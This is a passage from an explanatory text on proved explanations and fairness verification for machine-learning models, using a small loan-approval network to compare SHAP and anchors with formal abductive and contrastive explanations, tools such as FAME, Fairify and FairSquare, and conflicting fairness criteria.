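Anchors, which the same researchers published in 2018, looks for an if-then rule that fits the applicant and nearly always leads to the same decision. It estimates how often the rule does so from sampled inputs, typically with a target of 95%. If all applicants are equally likely, the rule "income at least 0.8 and debt at most 0.5" would pass for Ben, because the network approves 97.5% of the people who fit it. But the rest are all in group 1, and one of them differs from Ben only in group. The rule hides this, though it is what a regulator would most want to know about Ben's approval.

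SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, scores each feature by its contribution to the output. It has become one of the most widely used tools of this kind.

These methods can work with any model because they need only its outputs, but for the same reason they guarantee nothing about inputs they did not sample. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions a case in which the same explanation fitted both an approved loan application and a declined one.

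### Explanations with a guarantee

Two definitions replace sampling with a statement about every possible input. Let v be the applicant's details and c the model's decision about her.

A set X of features is an abductive explanation if

- every input that agrees with v on the features in X also gets the decision c, and
- no smaller set contained in X has this property.

A set Y of features is a contrastive explanation if

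- some input that agrees with v on all features outside Y gets a different decision, and
- no smaller set contained in Y has this property.

An abductive explanation answers "Why?" by listing details that were enough for the decision, regardless of the other details. The term comes from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. A contrastive explanation answers "Why not something else?" by listing details that could have changed the decision if they had been different.

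A simple procedure finds an abductive explanation. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied it to neural networks in 2019. The procedure starts with all the applicant's details fixed. It then frees each feature in turn, letting it take any value in its range, and uses a solver to check whether the decision can change. If the solver proves that it cannot, the feature stays free. Otherwise the procedure fixes it again. The features still fixed after one pass are the explanation.

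For Ana, the procedure could begin by freeing the group. With income 0.8 and debt 0.2, the score is 0.5 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. Both exceed 0.2, so she is approved in either group, and the group stays free. Next the procedure tries freeing her income. With an income of 0.3, the score is at most 0.1, so the decision can change and her income must stay fixed. Her debt must stay fixed too, because a debt of 0.7 would also bring the score down to 0.1. The explanation for Ana's approval is therefore her income and her debt.

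If Ben's group is freed, his score can fall from 0.3 to 0.1, which is a refusal. His income and debt are also necessary, so his explanation is "income 0.8, debt 0.5 and group 0". No shorter list would guarantee his loan. The explanation shows the bias in his case without anyone having to interpret the network's weights, but it doesn't show how often the network favours group 0.

One pass is enough because freeing more features can only make it easier to change the decision, so a feature that was necessary when the procedure tested it is still necessary at the end. A model with 784 inputs therefore needs at most 784 calls to the solver, even though it has 2^784 possible sets of features.

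### Hitting sets

A decision can have several explanations. Carla belongs to group 1, with income 0.1 and debt 0.7, and the network refuses her. Her income alone guarantees the refusal, because even with no debt she would have a gap of only 0.1 between income and debt. Her debt and group together also guarantee it, because even with the highest possible income her gap would be 0.3, and people in group 1 need more than 0.4.

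Carla also has two contrastive explanations. The network could approve her if her income and debt were different, or if her income and group were different. Changing any one detail would not get her approved.

| Carla's abductive explanations | Carla's contrastive explanations |
|---|---|
| income | income and debt |
| debt and group | income and group |

Each set on the left shares at least one feature with every set on the right, and would stop doing so if it lost any member. The reverse is also true. Mathematicians call such a set a minimal hitting set. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) presents the general theorem that the abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

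A set of features X guarantees a decision exactly when it overlaps with every contrastive explanation. If X has nothing in common with some contrastive explanation Y, we can keep X fixed, change the features in Y and get a different decision, so X did not guarantee the original one. If X overlaps with every contrastive explanation, the features outside X contain no complete contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot alter the decision.

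Programs can use the theorem to list explanations of both kinds. A program proposes a set of features that includes at least one from each contrastive explanation found so far, and a solver checks whether fixing those features guarantees the decision. If it does not, the program uses the solver's counterexample to find a new contrastive explanation, then proposes another set. If the program always proposes the smallest set it can, the first one that guarantees the decision is a smallest abductive explanation.

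The deletion procedure returns only one explanation, which depends on the order in which it frees the features. If it frees Carla's group first, it ends with her income. If it frees her income first, it ends with her debt and her group. A bank that always freed the group first could give her a correct, proved explanation that never mentioned her group. Yet at her level of debt, nobody in group 1 can get a loan at any income, while someone in group 0 can with an income above 0.9. Listing every explanation, or showing the contrastive ones as well, would reveal this.

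### What a Shapley value measures

SHAP's numbers are estimates of Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply the idea to Ana, we start out knowing nothing about her and reveal her details one at a time, noting how each changes the chance of approval. The Shapley value of a detail is its average effect over every possible order of revealing them.

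In symbols, let n be the number of features, and let φ(S) be the average decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, over all inputs that share the applicant's values for the features in S. The Shapley value of feature i is the sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of

|S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n! × (φ(S ∪ {i}) - φ(S))

The calculation needs an assumption about how common each kind of applicant is. Here the two groups are equally large, and incomes and debts are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

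| Details known | Chance of approval for Ana | Chance of approval for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| income | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| debt | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| group | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| income and debt | 1 | 0.5 |
| income and group | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| debt and group | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

We can reveal the three details in six orders. In two of them we reveal Ana's group first, which raises the chance of approval by 0.07. In one order we reveal it just after her income, and in another just after her debt, which raises the chance by 0.1 each time. In the last two orders we reveal it last, and it changes nothing. The average is (0.07 + 0.07 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 6, or about 0.057. The same calculation gives about 0.347 each for her income and her debt.

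So Ana's group has a positive Shapley value, although it made no difference to her decision and appears in none of her explanations. Marques-Silva and his colleagues regard such values as misleading, and they have found worse cases. In one, a function of four inputs, each 0 or 1, returns 1 only when the fourth input is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1. If all four inputs are 1, it returns 0. The first three inputs alone guarantee this result, so the fourth is irrelevant. Yet the fourth has a Shapley value of 0.17, while the others have values of -0.12 each, so a user who ranked the inputs by absolute Shapley value would put the irrelevant one first.

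When the fourth input is 0, the function cannot return 1, so learning that it is 1 raises the expected output a good deal if we don't yet know the others. Once we know the other three, learning the fourth has no effect, but the Shapley value averages over both situations. Positive and negative effects can also cancel. In another of Marques-Silva's four-input examples, a feature that appears in an abductive explanation has a Shapley value of exactly zero, while an irrelevant one has a value of 0.08.

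These tiny functions show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in practical models. SHAP's defenders can also reply that φ(S) is an average by definition, so the values describe average behaviour rather than what guarantees one decision. On this reading, the 0.057 is correct. The group changes the outcome for 14% of all possible applicants, and belonging to group 0 would have improved Ana's prospects if the bank had known nothing else about her.

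That reply is sound within limits, and the number may help an auditor who wants to know whether the group matters in general. But the bank knew Ana's income and debt. If it told her that her group had contributed to her approval, she would reasonably but wrongly conclude that someone like her in group 1 had a worse chance. The value is more informative for Ben. His group's Shapley value is 0.223, compared with 0.413 for his income and 0.113 for his debt, so a reader would at least notice the group.

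One repair keeps Shapley's averaging but redefines φ(S) as 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise. Ana's income and debt then get 0.5 each and her group gets zero, while Ben's three details get a third each. A feature that appears in no abductive explanation always gets zero, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. A simpler repair scores each feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. Both repairs need a solver to check many sets of features, so they lose much of the speed that made SHAP popular.

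### How often heuristic explanations are wrong

A solver can also test an explanation from another tool. For an anchor, it searches for an input that has the listed values but gets a different decision. Marques-Silva reports such tests on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. An explanation counts as incorrect if it has even one exception, and as redundant if it is sufficient but includes a feature it doesn't need.

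| Dataset | Incorrect | Redundant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The results were similar when the researchers took the features that LIME and SHAP ranked as important and treated them as explanations of the same kind.

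This test is very strict. Anchors allows some exceptions, so a rule that holds for 97.5% of applicants would count as incorrect here. The solver also considers every combination of values, including people who could not exist. Marques-Silva acknowledges this, and says that later tests, which excluded combinations that conflicted with patterns in the data, were less negative on average. He also cites a study that found a significant probability of exceptions. The table therefore gives little evidence of how often a user would meet an exception, but it does show that on four of the five datasets these explanations rarely guarantee the decision, although the word "anchor" suggests that they do.

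### What a guarantee costs

How hard an explanation is to compute depends on the model and on how short the explanation has to be. A minimal explanation no longer explains the decision if any feature is removed, while a smallest explanation has the fewest features possible. Carla's "debt and group" is minimal but not smallest, because "income" alone also explains the decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises what researchers have proved about the main classes of model.

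| Model | One minimal abductive explanation | Smallest abductive explanation | Smallest contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Neural network | one solver call per feature, each hard in the worst case | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |

An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in NP. Researchers believe that some problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ are harder than any in NP. Finding a smallest abductive explanation belongs to Σ₂ᵖ because a program has to search for a small set of features and, for each candidate set, rule out every possible counterexample. Similar hardness results hold for tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees.

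These are worst cases, and solvers often do much better. Marques-Silva's survey cites work in which proved explanations for random forests took less time to compute than heuristic ones. For neural networks, the computation required is still a serious obstacle.

Finding a proved explanation for a decision tree's answer takes little computation. The path through the tree can also be read as an explanation, but Marques-Silva shows that such paths often test more features than the decision needs. In one small tree that an algorithm had optimised for accuracy and size, a path tests five features, although two of them guarantee the result. Some trees have paths that test every feature when one would be enough.

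An ordered list of rules can also mislead its reader in the opposite way. In one of his examples, the second rule fires because features 2, 4 and 6 are all true. Those features are not sufficient for the answer, because the first rule must also fail to apply. Feature 2 is not necessary either, since a later rule gives the same answer without it. The proved explanation is features 3, 4 and 6, which is not the condition of any rule in the list.

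Marques-Silva concludes that even supposedly interpretable models need formal explanations, which challenges Cynthia Rudin's case for using readable models in courts and hospitals. His objection is stronger for deep trees with hundreds of branches, which some organisations use, than for a short list of rules. Extra conditions in a short list are a nuisance, but a person who can see the whole model can work out what would change its answer.

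### Explaining larger networks

Much recent work tries to avoid calling a slow solver for every feature. Gomes and colleagues first calculate interval limits for the network with the chosen feature free to vary. For Ana's group, the limits put the score between 0.3 and 0.5, which rules out a refusal without calling the solver. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the program still uses them to simplify the constraints before it calls the solver.

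They tested small networks, with three to eight layers of at most 16 neurons each. For a network of six layers with 12 neurons each that reads handwritten digits from 64 inputs, the time per explanation fell from about 19 seconds to 2. For a network of six layers with eight neurons each and 784 inputs, it fell from almost eight minutes to about two. On the simplest networks, the extra calculations made the program slower. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, got similar results with another shortcut, which divides the range of a feature into parts and simplifies the network separately for each. It reduced the time by more than 40% on some deeper networks but often increased it on smaller ones.

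Networks for images need a further compromise. Most methods let a free pixel change only by a small, stated amount, rather than take any value. The explanation then guarantees the decision as long as the listed pixels stay the same and the others stay within that limit. This guarantee is much weaker, and for a robust decision the explanation can be empty. For example, if Ana's income and debt could each vary by no more than 0.1 and her group could not change, the network would approve her for all values within those limits, so the explanation would not need to list any of her details.

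#### FAME

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) try to free many pixels at once. Testing pixels separately and then freeing all that pass would be unsound, as Carla's case illustrates. Freeing only her income or only her debt leaves the refusal certain, but freeing both makes a loan possible.

FAME handles such combinations with the linear bounds of CROWN, the method behind the leading verifier. The bounds give each pixel a score, which is the most that it could help a rival category, and they give the margin by which the network's original answer beats that rival. Any set of pixels can be free at the same time if their scores add up to no more than the margin. With scores of 2, 3 and 7 and a margin of 10, the program can free any two pixels but not all three. Each rival category has its own scores and margin. The program adds the pixel that uses the smallest share of any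 margin until nothing more fits. It then calculates new bounds, which are tighter because they allow changes to only a limited number of the remaining pixels at a time, and repeats the process until it can free no more.

The main comparison is with VeriX+, an earlier program that tests groups of pixels with the verifier Marabou. The researchers used images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs, and excluded images for which the network's answer was already robust. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to compute it. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, while a fully connected one links each neuron to every neuron in the next layer.

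| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 (14 s) | 225 (9 s) | 224 (14 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 (57 s) | 122 (6 s) | 114 (34 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 (56 s) | 333 (5 s) | 333 (9 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 (185 s) | 322 (7 s) | 322 (138 s) |

FAME was faster on all four networks, and its explanations were shorter on three of them. On its own, FAME doesn't guarantee that an explanation is minimal, because its bounds may be too loose to show that a pixel is unnecessary. Running VeriX+ afterwards removes any remaining unnecessary pixels but takes extra time.

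Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a larger network, a ResNet with five convolutional layers that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME finished on all 100 photographs, with each colour value allowed to change by up to two steps out of 255. A single round freed fewer than six of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed an average of 476 and took about 32 minutes per photograph on a powerful GPU. The complete program adds a final check of individual pixels, but its reported average is only 241, and the researchers do not explain the difference. An average explanation contains about 550 or about 780 pixels, depending on which figure is right. Either is more than half of the photograph.

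#### Relations between features

Ana's explanation fixes her income at 0.8 and her debt at 0.2, so it covers only two possible applicants, one in each group. The condition "income exceeds debt by more than 0.4" also guarantees her approval, and it covers everyone whose gap is that large. A list of features with fixed values cannot express this condition, because it relates income to debt.

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) compute statements of this kind. They give the solver the applicant's details together with the claim that the network decides differently. These contradict each other, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" along with a proof. Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a formula that is true of the applicant, mentions only the inputs, and still contradicts the different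 decision. The formula therefore explains the decision, and it can cover many other people.

To make the proof easier, the program can fix some neurons in the state they have for the applicant, either active or inactive, and add the conditions for those states to the explanation. Both neurons are active for Ana. If the program fixes them, her score is 0.5 or, in group 1, 0.3, and the program doesn't need to search. The second neuron is active only when income exceeds debt by more than 0.5, so this condition becomes the explanation, which is correct but narrower than it could be. A less restrictive version first finds a nearby input with a different decision and leaves unfixed any neurons that change state between the two inputs. For Ana, that could leave the second neuron unfixed and let the explanation cover smaller gaps between income and debt.

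The tests covered images and medical records, with 100 cases from each dataset and networks of up to 14 hidden layers with 50 neurons each. Each explanation had a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes. The group's earlier method, which did not guide or fix any neurons, never finished on networks with more than four layers, while the new versions could explain much deeper ones. They were also faster than VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, on every dataset except the heart-attack risk records, where VeriX was slightly faster. With 200 neurons per layer, more of the methods timed out.

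Fixing neurons did not make the explanations narrower in practice. On the smaller heart-attack networks, the versions that fixed every neuron covered everything the unrestricted ones did. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the simpler problem makes it easier for interpolation to generalise. However, the formulas are hard to read because they can take up megabytes. The group relies on other software to turn them into pictures, for example by showing how far each pixel of a digit could darken without changing the answer.

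### Are these good reasons?

A proved explanation can be correct but of little use to the person who receives it. The most common complaint is that these explanations are too long, and many researchers try to shorten them by allowing exceptions. Bassan and colleagues describe probabilistic explanations, which only need to guarantee the decision with a chosen probability, such as 95%, when the features outside the explanation vary at random.

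Allowing exceptions makes some explanations shorter but harder to compute. The deletion procedure works because fixing another feature never weakens a guarantee, but it can lower a probability. The loan network approves 25% of applicants with nothing fixed, and fixing Ben's debt at 0.5 lowers that to 20%. When exceptions are allowed, finding a minimal explanation is NP-hard even for a decision tree. This also brings back the problem with Ben's anchor, because all the exceptions may fall in one group.

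Bassan and colleagues find that this difficulty disappears for global explanations, which name features that settle the model's decisions on average over all inputs. Fixing more features can never make the decisions less settled on average, so a program can find a minimal set in polynomial time. This holds even for a neural network if a fixed sample of data stands in for all possible inputs. A global explanation would be more useful to an auditor than to Carla, because it doesn't refer to any one applicant.

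A guarantee can also be too cautious because it covers impossible inputs. If a network uses both age and years in the same job, an explanation may need to include both just to rule out a teenager with twenty years of employment. Constraints on the inputs can remove such cases. If nobody with an income of 0.8 had a debt above 0.3, Ana's income alone would guarantee her loan. But someone has to supply the constraints, or a program has to infer them from data, and if they are wrong, the explanation is no longer a guarantee.

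In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue that a set of pixels is the wrong level of description for explaining an image classifier's decision to a person, who thinks in terms of beaks and wings. They turn to prototype networks, such as the bird classifier from Rudin's group. These networks usually justify an answer by showing the few parts of training images, or prototypes, that best match the photograph. Those matches may not be enough to guarantee the answer.

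In an example from Soria and colleagues, a network classifies a bird as a royal penguin and shows a strong match for a royal penguin's beak. The bird scores 115 for royal penguin and 47 for emperor penguin. Another photograph could match the beak equally well but be a better match for two typical features of emperor penguins, raising the emperor score to 137. The network would then choose "emperor penguin", even though the explanation "because of the beak" would fit both photographs. Soria and colleagues therefore add matches to the explanation until the remaining ones can no longer change the answer. They use the known distances between prototypes to calculate how strong the remaining matches could be, without a solver.

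The guarantee is about matches as the network measures them, and even compressing the image can change those measurements. A proof that a match for a beak was sufficient for the decision does not show that the network recognised a beak.

Evidence about how people use these explanations is indirect. Bassan and colleagues cite experiments in which people predicted a model's behaviour better from sufficient or contrastive features than from scores for every feature. Soria and colleagues cite one experiment that cast doubt on the practical value of highlighting important pixels, and another that found prototypes understandable. The experiments on sufficient and contrastive features tested heuristic explanations, such as anchors, so they support the format but don't show that a proof helps the reader. The experiment on apartment prices also showed that people can predict a model well without catching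 its mistakes.

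## Can a model be proved free of bias?

The proved explanation of Ben's loan included his group, but it covered only his case. To show that its model treats nobody unfairly, a bank needs a specification of fairness, and researchers have proposed several that conflict. Some compare two people who differ only in their group, while others compare how often the model approves members of each group. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2016) described how to use program verification to check whether a model meets such specifications, much as engineers prove that a program never divides by zero.

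### Individual fairness

A protected feature is one that should not affect the decision, such as race, sex or, in the loan network, the group g. In the definition that Biswas and Rajan (2022) use in *Fairify*, a model M is individually fair if no two possible applicants x and x' meet all of these conditions:

- x and x' agree on every feature that is not protected
- they differ in at least one protected feature
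- M(x) ≠ M(x')

A counterexample is now a pair of applicants, so the verifier's formula contains two copies of the network:

- shared inputs: 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- copy with g = 0: s = ReLU(x1 - x2) - ReLU(x1 - x2 - 0.5)
- copy with g = 1: s' = ReLU(x1 - x2 - 0.2) - ReLU(x1 - x2 - 0.5)
- negated requirement: (s > 0.2 and s' ≤ 0.2) or (s ≤ 0.2 and s' > 0.2)

Ben's income of 0.8 and debt of 0.5 are a solution, because s is 0.3 and s' is 0.1. In general, the network approves people in group 0 when their income exceeds their debt by more than 0.2, and people in group 1 when the gap is more than 0.4. The decisions therefore differ exactly when the gap is above 0.2 and at most 0.4. The other half of the negated requirement would need a gap both above 0.4 and at most 0.2, which is impossible. This proves that nobody would gain by belonging to group 1.

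This question is harder than local robustness, because the applicants can be anyone and the second copy doubles the number of neurons.

Biswas and Rajan also define two variants. One of them, targeted fairness, applies the same test only to a region that the developer chooses, such as people with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week in sales. The loan network passes for incomes of at least 0.8 and debts of at most 0.3, because the gap is then at least 0.5 and both copies approve. It fails for incomes from 0.7 to 0.9 and debts from 0.1 to 0.3, although it approves everyone in group 0 within those ranges. The only violation is at income 0.7 and debt 0.3, where someone in group 1 scores exactly 0.2.

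The other variant, ε-fairness, also lets the ordinary features differ slightly, for example by five years of age. This can reveal a model that treats nearly identical people differently, but it is a very strict standard. Suppose the bank ignored group membership and approved every applicant whose income exceeded their debt by more than 0.2. With a debt of 0.5, someone in group 0 with an income of 0.71 would get a loan and someone in group 1 with an income of 0.69 would not. The verifier would report a violation even though group membership did not affect either decision. Any model with a cut-off on a continuous scale fails in the same way.

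### Fairify and later tools

Biswas and Rajan found that a state-of-the-art SMT solver could not settle the basic question for their networks even after days. Their program, Fairify, divides the set of inputs into parts and simplifies the network for each part. For incomes up to 0.5, for example, neuron h2 in the loan network is always zero, so Fairify could remove it there without changing any decision. Fairify finds such neurons by calculating interval limits on their values, then runs a separate solver check on individual neurons to find more.

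If this is still too slow, Fairify runs the network on sample inputs and removes neurons that were almost always inactive. A proof about the smaller network may not hold for the original, because a removed neuron could matter for a few applicants. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers could use the smaller network instead and report that it loses very little accuracy.

Researchers tested Fairify on 25 networks taken from the data-science site Kaggle and three earlier research projects. The networks perform three tasks in which fairness matters, such as predicting from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Fairify settled most queries within an hour.

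*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) criticises such tools because they cannot distinguish between counterexamples, which leaves developers no way to decide which to deal with first. Ben's case, for instance, does not show that the loan network's bias affects 14% of all possible applicants.

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which runs a network on an input and records the input's path through the active and inactive neurons. It then uses a solver to find an input that takes another path. PyFair is good at finding unfair pairs on existing benchmarks. To prove that a network has none, it must explore every path, and larger networks have far too many.

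Other researchers try to produce a fair network instead of only checking one. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) aims for certified individual fairness through training, and *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims for repairs that come with a proof. The loan network is easy to repair by changing the weight on g from 0.2 to zero. The two copies then compute the same function, so their outputs can never differ.

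### Group fairness

Group fairness compares rates of approval, which depend on who applies. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, use a definition inspired by guidance from the American commission on equal employment. For the loan network, it becomes:

Pr(approval, given group 1) / Pr(approval, given group 0) > 1 - ε

With ε = 0.1, the ratio must be above 0.9.

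Suppose income and debt are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. On a graph of income against debt, every possible applicant is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The approved applicants in group 0 fill a right-angled triangle with two sides of 0.8, whose area is 0.8²/2 = 0.32. For group 1, the sides are 0.6 and the area is 0.18. The approval rates are therefore 32% and 18%, and their ratio is 0.56, so the network fails.

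The same network passes with a different population, in which debts in group 1 run only from 0 to 0.56, with an average of 0.28, and everything else is unchanged. Someone in group 1 with debt x2 needs an income above x2 + 0.4, which has a probability of 0.6 - x2. The average over all debts is 0.6 - 0.28 = 0.32, so both groups have an approval rate of 32% and the ratio is exactly 1. Yet 52% of group 1 would get a loan under the rule for group 0, so the network still refuses a fifth of group 1 only because of their group, which the approval rates don't show.

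A model can also satisfy individual fairness but fail group fairness. The repaired network ignores g, so it is individually fair whoever applies. But if incomes in group 1 ran only from 0 to 0.8, it would approve 22.5% of that group and 32% of group 0, a ratio of 0.70.

#### FairSquare

FairSquare, a verifier by Albarghouthi and colleagues, takes two programs as input, one that makes the decisions and a population model that generates random applicants. It turns both into logical formulas. To work out how much of the population falls in the region where the decision is "yes", it uses an SMT solver to fill that region with boxes, because the probability of a box is easy to calculate.

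In the loan example, the box with incomes from 0.6 to 1 and debts from 0 to 0.4 fits inside the triangle for group 0, so that group's approval rate is at least 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The box leaves two smaller triangles, each with room for a smaller box, and so on. Similarly, boxes in the region where the network refuses people in group 1 give an upper limit on that group's approval rate. The table shows how the limits improve as boxes fill both triangles.

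| Boxes per triangle | Group 0 approval rate, at least | Group 1 approval rate, at most | Ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.225 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.2025 | 0.72 |

Seven boxes are enough to prove that the ratio is below 0.9, so the network is unfair by this definition. Albarghouthi and colleagues prove that the limits converge on the exact values, so adding boxes will eventually settle the question unless the ratio exactly equals the required value. They evaluated FairSquare on classifiers trained on real data.

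Sampling is a simpler alternative. If a program draws 5,000 applicants from each group, the chance that either observed approval rate is off by more than 5 percentage points is less than one in ten billion, by a standard inequality. Observed rates of 32% and 18% would then mean a true ratio of at most 0.23/0.27 = 0.85. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) presents VeriFair, a verifier that works by sampling. FairSquare's guarantee is stronger in theory because it never gives a wrong answer, while VeriFair allows a small probability of error. VeriFair's developers set that probability so low that it had essentially no effect on the results.

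Both tools take the population model as given. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, proposes making this assumption explicit by writing the task as D, M ⊨ P, meaning that model M has property P on data D. She argues against requiring a proof for every possible data distribution. For group fairness, such a proof would be impossible for any useful model, since there is always a population in which all the strong applicants belong to one group. Wing would rather cover all populations similar to a known one, but notes that nobody has settled how to define "similar". The assumptions about future applicants may also be the ones used to build the model. She suggests testing them separately with statistical tools, or starting from a description simple enough for a person to check.

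### BRIO and TPTND

An outside auditor may be able to see a program's decisions but not its code. BRIO (Bias, Risk and Opacity in AI), a project funded by Italy's Ministry of University and Research, develops logics for reasoning about such programs. In *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo define an algorithm as opaque to a particular person if that person lacks a justification for its input, procedure or output. The input includes the training data, so a network can be opaque even to someone who has all its weights.

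*Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, 2022) presents TPTND, a logic for checking whether an opaque program's results are close enough to a transparent reference for the program to count as trustworthy. Each line of a proof has the form Γ ⊢ φ, where Γ lists assumptions about probabilities and φ is a statement that holds under them.

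The example is a die, u, that might be loaded. Γ describes a fair die, and Δ stands for the unknown probabilities of u. Five of the first ten throws land on 5.

1. **Reference:** Γ ⊢ x : five, with probability 1/6.
2. **Sample:** Δ ⊢ u (10 throws) : five, with frequency 5/10.
3. **Test:** the 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 10 runs from 0.19 to 0.81, and 1/6 is outside it.
4. **Conclusion:** Γ, Δ ⊢ UTrust(u (10 throws) : five, with frequency 5/10).

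The confidence interval contains the probabilities consistent with the sample. A fair die would produce at least five fives in ten throws only about 1.5% of the time, which is below the test's 2.5% limit on each side. In this system, UTrust means "untrustworthy".

Twenty more throws produce 3 fives. TPTND's update rule combines the samples into 8 fives in 30 throws. The new interval runs from 0.12 to 0.46, which includes 1/6, so another rule derives Trust.

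D'Asaro and colleagues apply the same method to closed-source software that shortlists job applicants, using the proportion of women in the Italian population as the reference. With a shortlist of 30, they would distrust the software if fewer than 10 or more than 21 were women, so a shortlist with 7 women (23%) would fail the test. A shortlist of 10 with 2 women (20%) would pass, despite the smaller share, because the sample is too small to rule out chance.

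"Trust" therefore means only that the test found no significant difference, which is more likely with a small sample. Suppose an auditor compares the loan network's decisions for group 1 with group 0's approval rate of 32%. If the network approves 2 of 10 applicants, the interval runs from 3% to 56%, which includes 32%, so the auditor derives Trust. If it approves 18 of 100, the interval runs from about 11% to 27%, which excludes 32%, so the auditor derives UTrust. Even with a large sample, up to one fair program in twenty would fail the test at the 95% level, and more would fail at some point if the auditor repeated it after every new batch of decisions.

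The verdict also depends on the reference population. Software that puts 3 women on a shortlist of 10 fails if women make up 70% of that population. A TPTND proof records the reference, the sample and the threshold, so a critic can see which to dispute, but it cannot show that the sample was representative.

Genco (2026), in *A Strongly Normalising System of Dependent Types*, builds a related notion of trustworthiness into a small programming language. The language represents opaque programs as "oracles". Other programs can use an oracle's results but cannot inspect how it works. Genco proves that every program in the language eventually stops, including those that carry out the tests.

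### Statistical epistemic logic

*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) uses a logic of knowledge to state fairness requirements. In such logics, a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible world that she cannot rule out. In Kawamoto's statistical epistemic logic (StatEL), each possible world is a dataset. StatEL has formulas for three main kinds of fairness, illustrated here with loans.

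| Criterion | What must be the same in both groups |
|---|---|
| Independence (group fairness) | the share of applicants who get a loan |
| Separation (equalized odds) | the share who get a loan among those who would repay, and among those who would default |
| Sufficiency | the share who repay among those approved, and the share who would default among those refused |

Each criterion can allow a difference of up to ε. Under the even spread of incomes and debts, the loan network satisfies independence only if ε is at least 0.32 - 0.18 = 0.14.

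The logic can also describe the effect of changes in the data. Kawamoto uses its "know" operator to express robustness, meaning that a property still holds after small changes to every input. The same operator could apply to fairness. Suppose every applicant in a dataset has a gap above 0.5 or below 0.1, in the same proportions in each group. The groups' approval rates are equal, and they stay equal if each income and debt changes by up to 0.05, because no gap can move into the range where the model treats the groups differently. This is one way to define Wing's "similar" populations.

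A computer can check a StatEL formula without "know" operators in one pass through a finite dataset, but the result applies only to that dataset. The formula treats 2 approvals out of 10 and 2,000 out of 10,000 as the same rate, whereas TPTND takes sample size into account. However, TPTND's shortlisting example compares only the numbers of men and women, but separation would take into account who was qualified. Kawamoto says his paper provides a way to state these properties and leaves methods for verifying or guaranteeing them to future work.

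### Why the criteria conflict

The COMPAS dispute was between equal error rates, which separation requires, and a form of calibration close to sufficiency. Wing cites a paper by Chouldechova and another by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan for the result that some notions of fairness are incompatible. The proof for yes-or-no decisions needs only a little algebra.

Let p be the share of a group who would repay a loan. Let t be the share of those people whom the bank approves, and f the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. Approved repayers then make up p × t of the group, and approved defaulters make up (1 - p) × f. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an approved applicant repays:

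odds among those approved = p/(1 - p) × t/f

Suppose a bank approves a share t of the applicants who would repay and a share f of those who would default, and a share p of all applicants would repay. The odds that an approved applicant repays are then (t/f) × p/(1 − p). Separation requires t and f to be the same in both groups, and sufficiency requires these odds to be the same. If p differs between the groups, the odds differ too, unless f = 0 and every approved applicant repays. The same argument for refused applicants requires t = 1, so that every refused applicant would default. Both criteria can therefore hold only if the groups repay at the same rate or the model separates repayers from defaulters perfectly.

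An invented example has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 750 | 500 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 450 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 50 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Approved, of all applicants | 50% | 40% |
| Repay, of those approved | 90% | 75% |

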